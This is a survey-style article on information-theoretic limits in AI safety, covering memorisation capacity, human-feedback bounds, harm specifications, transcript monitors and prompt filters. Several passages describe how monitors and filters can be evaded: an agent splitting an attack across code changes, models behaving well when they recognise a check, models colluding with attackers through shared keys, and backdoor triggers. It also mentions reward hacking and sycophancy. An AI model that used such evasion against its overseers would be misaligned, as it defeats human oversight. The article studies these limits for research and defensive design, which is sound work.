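In a second experiment, they used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. LoRA freezes the original model and trains added parameters, which numbered between 104,448 and 208,896 in this experiment. The model had to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs (book identifiers). The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes and valid check digits. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum, with similar results for random numbers and ISBNs.

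These experiments support the predicted pattern of scores, but they don't show that the parameters had reached their storage capacity. An exact list of the random strings would take about 58 bits per string. The middle-sized network had one 16-bit parameter per string, but its scores carried only about 2 bits per fact.

### How much language models store

Several groups have measured how much information training can store in each parameter. Morris and colleagues trained models on random token sequences, which have no patterns to generalise from, and calculated how many bits the models' predictions would save in compressing the data. The saving levelled off as the dataset grew, and they took that plateau as the models' capacity. Raising parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits increased this capacity by only 9%.

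Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could answer every question about a set of random facts, such as which country a city is the capital of. The required width of the network grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the model also needs a table with one vector for each name, and this table held 99% of the parameters in the largest test. When all parameters are counted, the capacity levelled off at just over 2 bits per parameter.

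*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and got a much lower figure. The table also includes Basareh and colleagues' account of a study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li.

| Study | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 (16-bit), 3.8 (32-bit) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 2 after 1,000 exposures per fact, 1 after 100 |
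| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all recalled | 2.0–2.2 for larger datasets |
| Guo and Li, networks trained from scratch | Random strings | about 2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| Guo and Li, LoRA | Random numbers and ISBNs | 0.17–0.27 of the added parameters |

These figures are results for particular training methods, not converse bounds. A better method could store more.

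### Does memory run out in practice?

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 2 × 10¹² bits. Storing ten billion random facts with a false-acceptance rate of one in a billion would take 30 bits per fact, or 15% of that capacity in total. If the whole capacity were available for such facts, the theorem would rarely imply noticeable errors.

Guo and Li argue that the effective budget is much smaller. Common training techniques, such as stopping early or penalising large parameters, discourage pure memorisation. Random facts also compete with grammar, reasoning and other regularities, which reduce the training loss more and which models therefore tend to learn first. If Θ stands for these regularities and is independent of the facts K, then

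I(W;K) ≤ I(W;Θ,K) − I(W;Θ),

so every bit the model uses for regularities reduces what is left for facts.

As evidence, they cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. But that model had more than 600 parameters per profile, so it may well have had enough capacity to store the profiles but too few exposures to learn them. The theorem covers this case because it concerns the information a model has actually stored, but the remedy would be more training on those facts, not a larger model.

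Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when the facts in the training data exceed a model's capacity, the model recalls fewer than its capacity would allow. The effect is worse when some facts are much more frequent than others. They propose removing some facts from the training data.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides the best evidence that model size limits the recall of obscure facts. Li wrote a benchmark of 1,400 questions of varying obscurity and calibrated it on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did not measurably outperform older ones of the same size. This is consistent with a storage limit, because a model cannot work out facts like the year a museum opened (about 9 bits) from other knowledge. However, larger models often train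 on more text too. The score also counts only correct answers, so it doesn't measure how often a model accepts a false one.

For better-known facts, storage does not seem to be the main problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually reproduce it after reading the preceding text of the article. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. The recall test was stricter, requiring correct answers to four versions of a question, which may explain part of the gap. Still, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly, which would be impossible if the information were missing. This may not hold for facts outside Wikipedia that appear only a few times in the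 training data.

### Rules, refusals and documents

Many real facts are not random. A model that stores everyone's parents can derive their grandparents with a rule. Suppose a model has 6.64 million bits for a million facts, which allows an f of 1%. If a rule lets it derive half of the facts from the other half, it has twice as much memory for each fact it must store, and f can fall to 0.01%, ignoring the memory needed to learn the rule. If the model instead used 2 million bits to learn rules and none of the million facts followed from them, f would rise from 1% to 4%.

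Xu and colleagues proved a bound that includes this competition and tested the idea on small transformers, using an artificial network of facts structured like a family tree. Increasing the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 caused more false acceptances at a given model size, though larger models performed better. Adding more derivable facts to the training data did not always help the models judge the underlying facts.

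Guo and Li's set-up also has no separate category for "I don't know". It counts a refusal to confirm a true statement as a rejection, although most users would prefer a refusal to a denial. A model that refuses every question about phone numbers needs no memory for them and never confirms a false one. The result that confident errors are optimal depends on the logarithmic loss. Training that penalises such errors more heavily than refusals could favour a different pattern of scores.

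Retrieval removes the memory limit more directly, because the bound assumes that the model stores facts only in its parameters and so doesn't apply when the model can look them up in documents. A billion statements of 100 bytes each fit on a 100-gigabyte disk. The model can still retrieve the wrong document or extract the wrong information from the right one, but limited parameter memory does not make those errors unavoidable.

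## Human feedback and the specification of harm

No database lists what people want from an AI system, so developers have people compare or rate a model's answers and train it to give the ones they prefer, or they write down rules. Several papers argue that information theory limits alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. These limits would be bad for safety because they would constrain the defender, here a developer who wants such a system. They are also far more general than bounds on a single detector or test, and they depend more on premises that nobody has measured.

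### Feedback as a channel with two stages

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats a person who gives feedback as a channel. The person has a target U, which is what they really want, and forms a judgement H, which loses detail because attention and memory are limited. They then express H as feedback Y, such as a rating. The learner sees only Y and the context S, such as the question the model answered. Each of the two stages, from U to H and from H to Y, has a capacity, which is the most information it can pass on in a given context. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback carries no more information about the target than the smaller of the two capacities. Let C be this smaller capacity averaged over contexts.

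The proof considers M equally likely targets, each with its own best action. Losses range from 0 to 1. The best action for a target has a loss of at most ε, and any action that points to a different target has a loss of at least ε + Δ. A learner with a low loss would therefore reveal the target, and Fano's inequality limits how often anyone can guess it. The result is

average loss ≥ (ε + Δ)·(1 − (C + log 2)/log M),

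or zero if the bracket is negative.

Suppose a user wants one of 1,024 moderation policies, each consisting of ten yes-or-no choices, and any wrong choice counts as complete failure (ε = 0, Δ = 1). The user's judgement preserves 6 bits about the policy, and the user answers on an eight-point scale, which carries at most 3 bits. C is then 3 bits, and the loss is at least 1 − (3 + 1)/10 = 60%. A 64-point scale could raise C to 6 bits and lower this bound to 30%. A finer scale would not lower it further, because the user's judgement preserves only 6 bits.

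These numbers are invented. Cao lists measuring capacity as a priority for future work, and there seems to be no published measurement for a real alignment task.

The floor also depends on how different the targets are. For rankings, the paper measures loss as the share of pairs in the wrong order and suggests using every possible order as a target. Ten items have 3.6 million orders, but two orders may differ in only one of 45 pairs, so Δ is 0.022. Even with no feedback, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at least 2.1%, whereas a random order gets half the pairs wrong on average. Using fewer targets that differ in more pairs can give a higher floor.

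Cao pairs the floor with an upper bound on the loss. This bound grows with the KL divergence between the trained model's distribution and a fixed prior. With m feedback examples, a channel of capacity C contributes up to mC nats to the divergence. The bound divides the divergence by 2m and takes the square root, so the m cancels and leaves a term of √(C/2). At a capacity of 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, this term alone equals 1, the highest possible loss. In this form, the upper bound is vacuous for all but very narrow channels.

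### Does more feedback help?

Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot reduce the loss below the floor. This follows from the theorem's setup, in which the learner acts on a single piece of feedback about each target and every training example has a new target. More examples can teach the learner how people express themselves, but they contain no information about the next person's target.

Developers, however, often collect many judgements about the same values. If one target produces k independent pieces of feedback, they can carry up to kC in total, and kC replaces C in the formula. In the example with an eight-point scale, the floor falls from 60% with one rating to 30% with two and zero with three. This calculation assumes that the user judges afresh each time. Repetition can correct slips of expression and attention, but not a fixed misunderstanding. If the user forms one judgement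 and only expresses it repeatedly, the ratings together carry at most the 6 bits that the judgement preserved, and the floor does not fall below 30%.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* also offers an explanation for sycophancy and for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward. Once the useful information has filled the channel, further training fits the quirks of the feedback instead. This is plausible, but raters who like flattery would produce sycophancy even in a channel with unused capacity. The paper recommends treating alignment as interface design, by measuring the capacity of feedback and deciding which values to allocate it to.

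Repeated comparisons can also show how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one answer over another depends on the difference in their utilities. Given enough comparisons based on a single set of utilities, standard estimation recovers those utilities up to an added constant. Comparisons pooled from users with different utilities are harder to interpret.

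Suppose each user compares answers A and B once. In one population, two thirds of users choose A with probability 70%, and the rest choose it with probability 10%. In a second population, A and B swap roles. Both populations choose A exactly half the time, so their data have the same distribution. But under the Bradley–Terry model, B has the higher average utility in the first population and A in the second. By the two-point method, any rule for picking the better answer therefore has an error rate of 50%, averaged over the two populations, even with unlimited users. This lower bound is informative, but asking each user for three independent comparisons removes it. In that case, 22.9% of the first population would choose A every time, compared with 26.1% of the second, so the data could distinguish the two.

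*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) proves a lower bound on the communication needed for alignment rather than on the error. It models alignment as agreement between rational agents, and proves that they can agree with arbitrarily high probability. The communication required can be exponential, for example when the number of possible states of a task grows exponentially with the length of its description. No protocol can avoid exponential communication when the agents must agree on exponentially many distinct tasks. More feedback can therefore overcome an error floor in principle but require too much communication to be practical.

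### What a model knows before the feedback

The proof of the floor also assumes that all M targets are equally likely and that the context gives no clue to the right one. Language models are pretrained on large amounts of text, much of which describes what people want. If pretraining settles seven of the ten choices in the moderation example, eight policies remain. The user can pick one of eight with a single 3-bit rating, so the floor is zero. Pretraining helps less where people disagree or one user's wishes are unusual.

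*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how little information is needed to adapt a pretrained model. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance, with access to the model. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough for strong performance in mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. After pretraining alone, the required program was often megabytes or gigabytes long, and later training reduced it to less than a kilobyte.

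If a three-kilobyte program (24,000 bits) is sufficient for the task, no converse bound can show that a developer needs more than 24,000 bits of feedback. At one bit per comparison, that is a feasible amount of data. The experiments did not test human values, which may take more information to describe.

### Can a specification contain everything about harm?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible, whether developers write it as rules or derive it from data. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and T the specification. The theorem states that

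I(O;T) < H(O).

By definition, I(O;T) = H(O) − H(O|T), and the remaining uncertainty H(O|T) cannot be negative, so I(O;T) is at most H(O). The data-processing inequality also gives only "at most", not "strictly less than". The two sides are equal when the specification determines which situations are harmful. The proof sketch excludes that case by adding the premise that harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks, but this premise already assumes the conclusion.

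Externality alone does not create a gap. The result of a coin toss is external to a notebook, but a correct note of the result contains the whole bit. Similarly, if an ethics committee rules on 1,000 hospital cases, a table of its rulings specifies them completely. The premise is more plausible in an open-ended world, where cases keep arising that no rule foresaw. It is reasonable to believe this about harm, but information theory does not prove it.

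A second argument starts from the ambiguity of the word "harm", which can mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage. Young defines semantic entropy as the entropy of the distribution over such meanings, and conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment if it is above zero. Young's supporting argument treats positive entropy as if it ruled out full knowledge, but the coin toss is again a counterexample. A specification can also state which meaning it uses. A harder case is moral disagreement, such as over whether a hospital should first treat five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. If there is no agreed answer, more detailed rules do not create one, and human overseers face the same problem.

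A shorter paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), adds the condition that H(O) > 0. The original theorem needs this condition because when H(O) = 0, both sides are zero and the strict inequality is false. The shorter paper still derives strictness from data processing together with externality, so the objection to the premise still applies.

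Even if the premise holds, the theorem does not determine the size of the gap. Young gives an example of 1,000 medical triage scenarios with H(O) = 0.8 bits and a system whose predictions carry 0.4 bits of information about harm. If the specification itself left 0.4 bits of uncertainty, Fano's inequality would imply that anyone relying on it misclassifies at least 7.9% of cases. A gap of 0.001 bits would also satisfy the theorem, but the minimum error rate would then be only about one in 15,000.

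The proposed measurements would not settle which figure is closer. The paper suggests estimating H(O) from disagreement between people who label the cases. But if everyone agreed on exactly which 24% of the scenarios were harmful, H(O) would still be 0.8 bits, even with no disagreement. The 0.4 bits are also calculated from the system's predictions, and a system may use its specification badly. By the data-processing inequality, the specification carries at least as much information as the predictions, so the true gap may be smaller than the measured one.

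Young concludes from the result that researchers should stop pursuing complete specifications and instead build systems that recognise uncertainty and act cautiously. The paper acknowledges that precise quantification is difficult and that others could challenge its assumptions. The shorter paper recommends physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does. Both recommendations make sense for any developer who suspects that the rules have gaps, even without a proof that gaps are unavoidable.

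### Would the safety rules fit in a network?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that no feasible neural network could store the rules needed for real-world safety without losing general ability. Yao measures a safe policy by its incompressible information, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argues that this length is large because safety combines many independent and arbitrary rules, such as laws and cultural taboos, which hardly compress. Yao presents the claim as a theorem but supports it with only a three-sentence sketch, and estimates neither the size of the rules nor the capacity of a network.

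Ten million pages of rules, at 3,000 characters per page and 8 bits per character, would take about 2.4 × 10¹¹ bits uncompressed. Experiments on memorised facts have found that models store roughly 2 bits per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters could store about eight times as much. The number of pages is a guess, and applying rules takes more than storing their text, but a model can also look rules up instead of storing them.

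Other parts of the paper conflict with the claim. A passage on earlier research describes safety as "a highly compressible concept". One proof that safe policies are rare assumes that only one function is safe, such as the one that outputs 0 for every input. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no functions of a ten-bit input, but one line of code computes this one. A behaviour can therefore be extremely rare among all possible behaviours and still have a very short description.

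Yao also sampled 50,000 random linear policies and found that 0.372% of them kept the probability of a hazard below 1%. Specifying this group takes log₂(1/0.00372), or about 8 bits, and finding a member by random sampling would take about 270 draws on average. The experiment is far simpler than a language model, but it does not support the idea that safety requires more information than a network can hold.

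The abstract says alignment rests on "a fundamental logical contradiction", but the discussion describes the results as constraints and explicitly not a declaration of impossibility. Yao concludes that developers must limit capability, accept risks they cannot rule out, or find approaches that do not depend on verifying behaviour against a specification. The paper's arguments about geometry, computation, rare data and training do not depend on the storage claim.

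### When the overseer distinguishes fewer situations

*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) derives a communication limit from differences in memory. An agent with little memory treats some histories as the same situation, and an agent with more memory can tell some of those histories apart. Suppose the agent with more memory sends the other R bits per step to help it act on the sender's intentions. If one of the receiver's situations contains more than 2^R situations that the sender distinguishes, at least two of them must share a message, and the receiver will confuse them.

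If all situations are equally common, the threshold is log N_A − log N_B, where N_A and N_B are the numbers of situations that the larger and smaller agents distinguish. In one simulated environment these were 781 and 289, which gives 1.43 bits per step. When some situations are much more common than others, the relevant quantity is the entropy of the larger agent's situation given the smaller agent's. Nixon calculates 0.29 bits for random behaviour and 0.08 bits for near-optimal behaviour. The counting formula is therefore not a general lower bound, although the paper's corollary on human–AI alignment presents it as one.

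The formula is also a poor guide to the rate a practical code needs. In a test where the permitted distortion shrank as the task got longer, the lowest successful rates were 5 to 12 bits per step, while the formula gave 0.43 to 2.29 bits.

In feedback training, a choice between two answers conveys at most 1 bit. Nixon predicts that the amount of feedback needed for alignment grows linearly with the capacity gap and logarithmically with the required accuracy. The logarithmic part comes from a particular coding scheme, so it describes an amount that is sufficient under certain assumptions, not necessarily the minimum. Nixon calls these predictions "scaling forms" and says they cannot be used to calculate a number for a particular human and language model, because nobody knows how many situations either distinguishes.

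The theorem also treats the AI as the sender and the human as the receiver, but feedback travels from the human to the AI. In this model, the agent that distinguishes more situations can always work out which situation the other perceives, so the threshold in the direction of feedback is zero. The model leaves out the values that only the human knows, which are the reason for collecting feedback.

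The result fits better where an AI has to explain its decisions to an overseer. If the AI distinguished a million times as many situations as the overseer, all equally common, the formula would require about 20 bits per step. A written sentence could convey that much if the overseer understood it, but a warning light that is only on or off could not.

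## Which assumptions make a bound informative or vacuous

If the same person gives three independent ratings, the lower bound on the loss from human feedback falls from 60% to zero under the same theorem. The other limits are just as sensitive to their assumptions. The table compares the nine cases on six points: how well anyone knows the key quantity, which systems the bound covers, what further access would remove it, how many samples the observer has, what the proof assumes about prior probabilities, and whether a known method comes close to the bound.

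| Case | Key quantity | Covers | What removes the limit | Samples | Prior | Known method close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-text detection | TV, with only lower bounds measured | Given text sources | Watermark key | One text, or many if independent | Equal shares of human and AI text | Yes in theory, but it needs the true distributions |
| Transcript monitors | TV, exact only in a benchmark | Given system | Second run | One transcript | Half of runs leak | Yes, a 20-line program |
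| Tests before release | Trigger rate, assumed | Worst model | Knowing what to test, or internal access | Independent random inputs | None | Within a factor of four for the hardest pair |
| Self-modification gates | Separation of safe and unsafe changes, estimated in small systems | Given distributions and schedules | More tests per change, or a proof | One decision per change | None | Yes, for bell curves |
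| Private training | Leakage, capped by added noise | Every attacker | Outside knowledge of the secret | Leaks add up over releases | Often a uniform secret | Yes for simple mechanisms, not for GPT-2 |
| Memorisation | Correlation within categories, unmeasured in language models | Every learner, on constructed tasks | More examples per category | Independent examples | Random categories | Up to a logarithmic factor |
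| Unlearning | Number of datasets behind one model, constructed | Worst dataset | Stored counts or data | One or more requests | None | Yes, for simple learners |
| False recall | Bits per fact, at most the size of the parameters | Random facts | Retrieval | Many facts | All statements equally plausible | Yes, and trained networks come within 12–22% |
| Human feedback | Channel capacity, unmeasured | Every learner | Repeated ratings, pretraining | One judgement per target | Equally likely targets | None shown |

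### Quantities, systems and access

All of these limits require an upper bound on what the observer could learn, but experiments usually provide a lower bound. Experiments can therefore show much more easily that a limit is vacuous for a particular system than that it is informative. Reliable upper bounds come from how the system is designed. Xu fixed the total variation distance of the monitoring benchmark in advance, and a developer who trains with differential privacy decides how much noise to add.

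Designers cannot easily control how often triggers occur in deployment. Testers without inputs from real users can use substitutes, and Srivastava shows that this adds an error of at most τL to the estimated risk, where τ is the total variation distance between substitute and real inputs and L is the extra loss on triggers. But testers cannot measure either τ or the trigger rate before release.

A limit that covers all conceivable systems may have little bearing on a particular one. For any transcript, there could be a compliant system and a leaking system that both produce it. Xu warns against confusing this possibility with a total variation distance of zero (TV = 0), which means that two particular systems produce every transcript with the same probability. An assistant that gives a blood group as a delivery address might be compliant but broken, so the transcript does not prove a leak.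 A monitor that blocks such transcripts will still almost always be right if compliant systems rarely make that mistake.

Srivastava's worst-case models also lack the regularities that practical backdoor defences look for. Some defences search for groups of inputs with similar internal activations, and others change inputs slightly and check whether the model's behaviour is unusually sensitive. The triggers in these worst-case models are scattered at random and leave neither pattern, but triggers in an ordinary trained model might.

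More access can remove the limit on a monitor's accuracy without making the monitor accurate. When Xu gave monitors the user's true stored value, the evidence was complete and the limit rose to 100%. Without a rule for comparing the values, the monitors still averaged only 68.2%, and one scored 49%. Running a request again has a different weakness, because a system that recognised the second run as a check could behave well during it. A clean result therefore applies only to the runs that the monitor saw.

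More reasoning about the same evidence cannot help when TV is zero. Xu applies this to debate, a proposed form of oversight in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge. If the debaters have only the transcript, their arguments contain no further information about whether a leak occurred.

### Samples, priors and matching methods

The number of runs a monitor needs depends on how much of each response it compares. Suppose a response can take m values and the monitor does not know how often a compliant system gives each one. Xu cites a theorem that puts the number of runs at the order of

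max(m^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), m^(1/2)/ε²),

where ε is twice the total variation distance to be detected. For ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, this is 200 runs with four possible values and about 29,000 with 50,000. Both figures assume independent runs. A cache that returns the same stored answer to every repeat would leave the monitor with a single sample.

Priors can change a bound's meaning even when the evidence stays the same. The 35% error floor for the auditor with one transcript assumed that half of all systems were unsafe. If only 1% are unsafe, the auditor can approve every system and be wrong 1% of the time. No rule based on that transcript has a lower average error, even though this one catches no unsafe systems. The lower limit on the sum of the two error rates, 1 − TV, does not depend on how common unsafe systems are, so it is more useful when harm is rare. An attacker's chance of naming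 a secret, however, always depends on how easy the secret was to guess beforehand.

When a known method nearly reaches a bound, a better algorithm can improve on it only slightly. Guo and colleagues conclude from their experiments that their bound on attackers can be a strong indicator of actual protection. A wide gap, such as the one in the 500-category memorisation task, is harder to interpret, because a better learner could store less or a better proof could show that learners must store more than the current bound requires.

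### Information that a limited observer can use

Information-theoretic bounds assume the observer has unlimited computing power. This strengthens a guarantee against attackers, but it can make a limit on a defender far too loose. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. The two-point bound might therefore allow a detector of hostile plans to be close to 100% accurate, even though every feasible detector does no better than guessing.

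Their alternative measures information relative to a family V of predictors, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a certain size. A predictor f receives either the observation x or nothing, written ∅, and returns a probability for each value of Y. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −ln f[x](y).

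The usable information is the reduction in this loss from seeing X:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The family V must allow its predictors to ignore x, so usable information I_V is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a transcript contains two yes-or-no flags, each set by a fair coin, and the agent has broken a rule exactly when the flags differ. Together, the flags carry 1 bit of information about the violation. A logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each flag, can use none of it, because each flag alone is unrelated to the violation. If someone first computes whether the flags differ and adds the result as a third flag, a logistic regression can use the full bit.

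Processing can therefore increase usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because the processing creates no new information about Y but makes existing information easier to use. Presenting the same evidence better can thus help a monitor more than a longer transcript would. Xu cites a 2026 experiment in which an AI agent spread an attack over several changes to a program. Monitors that only read more of the accumulated history remained easy to evade. A monitor that tracked links between suspicious changes, used together with other monitors, cut the evasion rate from 93% to 47%.

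A limit based on usable information applies only to predictors in the family V. A more capable monitor may belong to a larger family, in which case the limit would no longer apply. A limit based on mutual information holds however capable the monitor is. In Xu's decomposition, the part of a monitor's error that comes from limited knowledge can also shrink as monitors learn more.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also makes information depend on the observer's computing power, and separates learnable structure from apparent randomness. A pseudorandom generator expands a short seed into a long sequence. An unlimited observer would find little more information in the sequence than in the seed, while a limited observer sees only noise. The rules of a board game are also short, but a program can learn a great deal from them by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues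 call the structure that a limited observer can extract "epiplexity", and estimate it roughly from how far a model's loss falls during training. Epiplexity does not by itself limit any detector's error.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Cryptography can be used to prove limits on AI safety mechanisms that have limited computing power. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers an untrusted language model behind a prompt filter, a program that decides which requests reach the model. The filter's developer can query the model but cannot inspect its parameters. The filter must accept nearly all innocent prompts and reject those that lead to harmful output.

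One proof shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors. The model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not. A filter with unlimited computation could recognise the harmful prompts, so the information-theoretic bound would be close to vacuous here, even though every fast filter is close to guessing.

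The speed difference is realistic, since operators want filters that cost much less than the model. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be aligned, and that its developer might as well use it in place of the model. This last argument is less convincing, because a company could trust a model to classify prompts without trusting it to write code or control a robot.

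Two further theorems cover filters with any practical amount of computing power, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the attacker uses the model's public key, which the filter may also know. Ball and colleagues prove related limits for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

Output filters have access to the model's answer as well as the prompt, but they can fail too. For every model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. However, the definition of harm depends on content that no efficient program could extract from the output. A reader with ordinary computing power could not extract it either, so the result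 matters mainly when harm becomes visible only after someone acts on the answer, as might happen with a business plan that has unforeseen consequences.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models may behave in contrived ways, but respond that apparently artificial weaknesses in cryptography have repeatedly led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. Their theorems show that nobody can guarantee an external filter for every untrusted model, which is a good reason to inspect a model's internals. The theorems do not show how often filters fail on the models that companies use.

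### Estimating mutual information from samples

An auditor might hope to avoid assumptions by measuring mutual information directly. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that samples alone can certify only small amounts. Consider any method that takes N independent samples of a pair (X, Y) and reports a lower bound on I(X;Y) that is correct with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. For N of at least 50, the reported bound is, with probability at least 96%, no larger than

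2 ln N + 5 nats.

A million samples can certify at most about 47 bits, and a trillion about 87. Certifying 1,000 bits would take more than 10¹⁴⁹ samples.

The argument is simplest for KL divergence. Suppose the auditor knows P exactly, has N samples from Q, and wants to certify that KL(P‖Q) is large. Let Q′ be a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. Q′ is at least P/N everywhere, so KL(P‖Q′) is at most ln N. With probability at least one quarter, N samples from Q′ include none from P and look exactly like samples from Q. A method that is almost always correct for Q′ must therefore almost always report at most ln N for Q too, however large the true divergence is. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the consequence, which is that the required sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information.

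For memorisation, each sample consists of a fresh dataset and the model trained on it, so it requires a complete training run. With 1,000 runs, a developer could certify at most 27 bits this way, while a large model may store trillions. Experiments on memorised random data avoid the limit because the researchers chose the data's distribution and know its entropy, so they only have to show how well the model helps to reconstruct the data. McAllester and Stratos stress that their theorem applies only to methods that are valid for every distribution, and that further assumptions may allow larger bounds.

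A converse needs an upper bound on leakage, which samples alone cannot provide. Suppose a service prints a confidential file of eight million random bits in one response out of a million, and otherwise reveals nothing. It leaks about 8 bits per response on average. A million test responses have a 37% chance of missing the event, in which case they look the same as responses from a service that leaks nothing. A larger file would raise the average leakage without making the event easier to find. Certifying an upper bound therefore requires a known limit on the channel, such as added noise or a maximum message length.

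Estimation is possible when the set of possible values is finite and known, but it is often impractical. According to *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014), if X and Y can each take k values, estimation requires on the order of k²/ln k samples. That is about 230 million samples for two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for two phrases of two tokens each.

Researchers can still make useful estimates without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating the entropy of X and the entropy of X given Y separately, each from the loss of a trained predictor, and subtracting the second from the first. Both losses overestimate the true entropies, so their difference can be too high or too low. In synthetic tests, this method worked better than methods that estimate a lower bound. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier proof that a popular neural estimator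 needs only a moderate number of samples.

Usable information is easier to estimate because the family of predictors is limited. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound with two terms. If log-probabilities stay between −5 and 5, the term for sampling error is 0.027 nats with a million samples and 95% confidence. The other term grows with the flexibility of the family and is not guaranteed to be small for a large neural network. Training may also fail to find the best predictor in the family, which makes the estimate too low.

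### Do impossibility results end research programmes?

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) lists corollaries that are supposed to "eliminate entire research programs", including interpretability research, automated safety verification and debate. The argument starts from universal approximation, the ability of neural networks to approximate any continuous function. Yao claims that almost all smooth functions have a dense set of points where a tiny change in input drastically changes the behaviour, and that every useful network must have such points too. Yao then argues that any program able to check these networks would need the same flexibility and would therefore be unsafe itself.

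This does not follow. Universal approximation describes a family of networks, which includes networks that always output zero. What other members of the family can do does not determine how a particular trained network behaves. Yao's main mathematical support is a theorem by Hassler Whitney, but Whitney showed that a typical smooth map between two planes has folds along curves and cusps at isolated points, and these folds and cusps are far from dense. A safety check also need not be a universal approximator. For example, Scrivens's verifier for self-modifying systems only measures a distance and compares it with a threshold. Yao is right that slightly altered inputs can fool many current networks, but this does not prove that all useful networks are uncontrollable.

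*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) draws much narrower conclusions from a theorem about computability, which concerns whether any algorithm can solve a problem, given unlimited time. The paper considers a guard that examines each output of a language model that can produce every finite string. A guard can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases but not for the rule "block every program that would ever perform a harmful action", so every guard applying that rule misjudges infinitely many outputs.

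Their paper, published in November 2026, states, "The results give no positive lower bound on average error." For any distribution of outputs, some finite list of outputs accounts for 99.9% of the probability. A guard that passed the permitted outputs on that list and blocked everything else would never pass a forbidden output, and it would block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. The theorem does rule out a single procedure that builds such a guard from every list.

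Amer and colleagues also identify what an engineer can change. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many, so a perfect guard exists, although it may be impractical to build. If a monitor can observe and stop each action of a running program, it can block a specified set of harmful actions perfectly, even though no guard can predict them all from the program's text. They recommend that rules for guards specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the expected adversary. The adversary matters because a low average error does not limit the damage from attacks. If 1% of uses are attacks, 10% of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $1,000 per use.

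*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, goes further and treats impossibility results as design specifications. A result qualifies if engineers can compute its boundary from observable properties of the system, and if it quantifies the loss from crossing that boundary and provides a rule for what to do instead. The thesis bases this approach on Shannon's theory of communication, in which a channel's capacity determines how fast a sender can transmit reliably and coding provides a way to do it.

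Differential privacy meets these conditions well. The developer sets ε, a formula limits the attacker's success, and the design rule is to keep ε well below the logarithm of the number of possible secrets. The limits on AI-text detectors, human feedback and specifications of harm do not meet them, because nobody knows their key quantities. These three limits are not yet specifications by Guo's definition, so the thesis's claim that "Every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule" is too strong.

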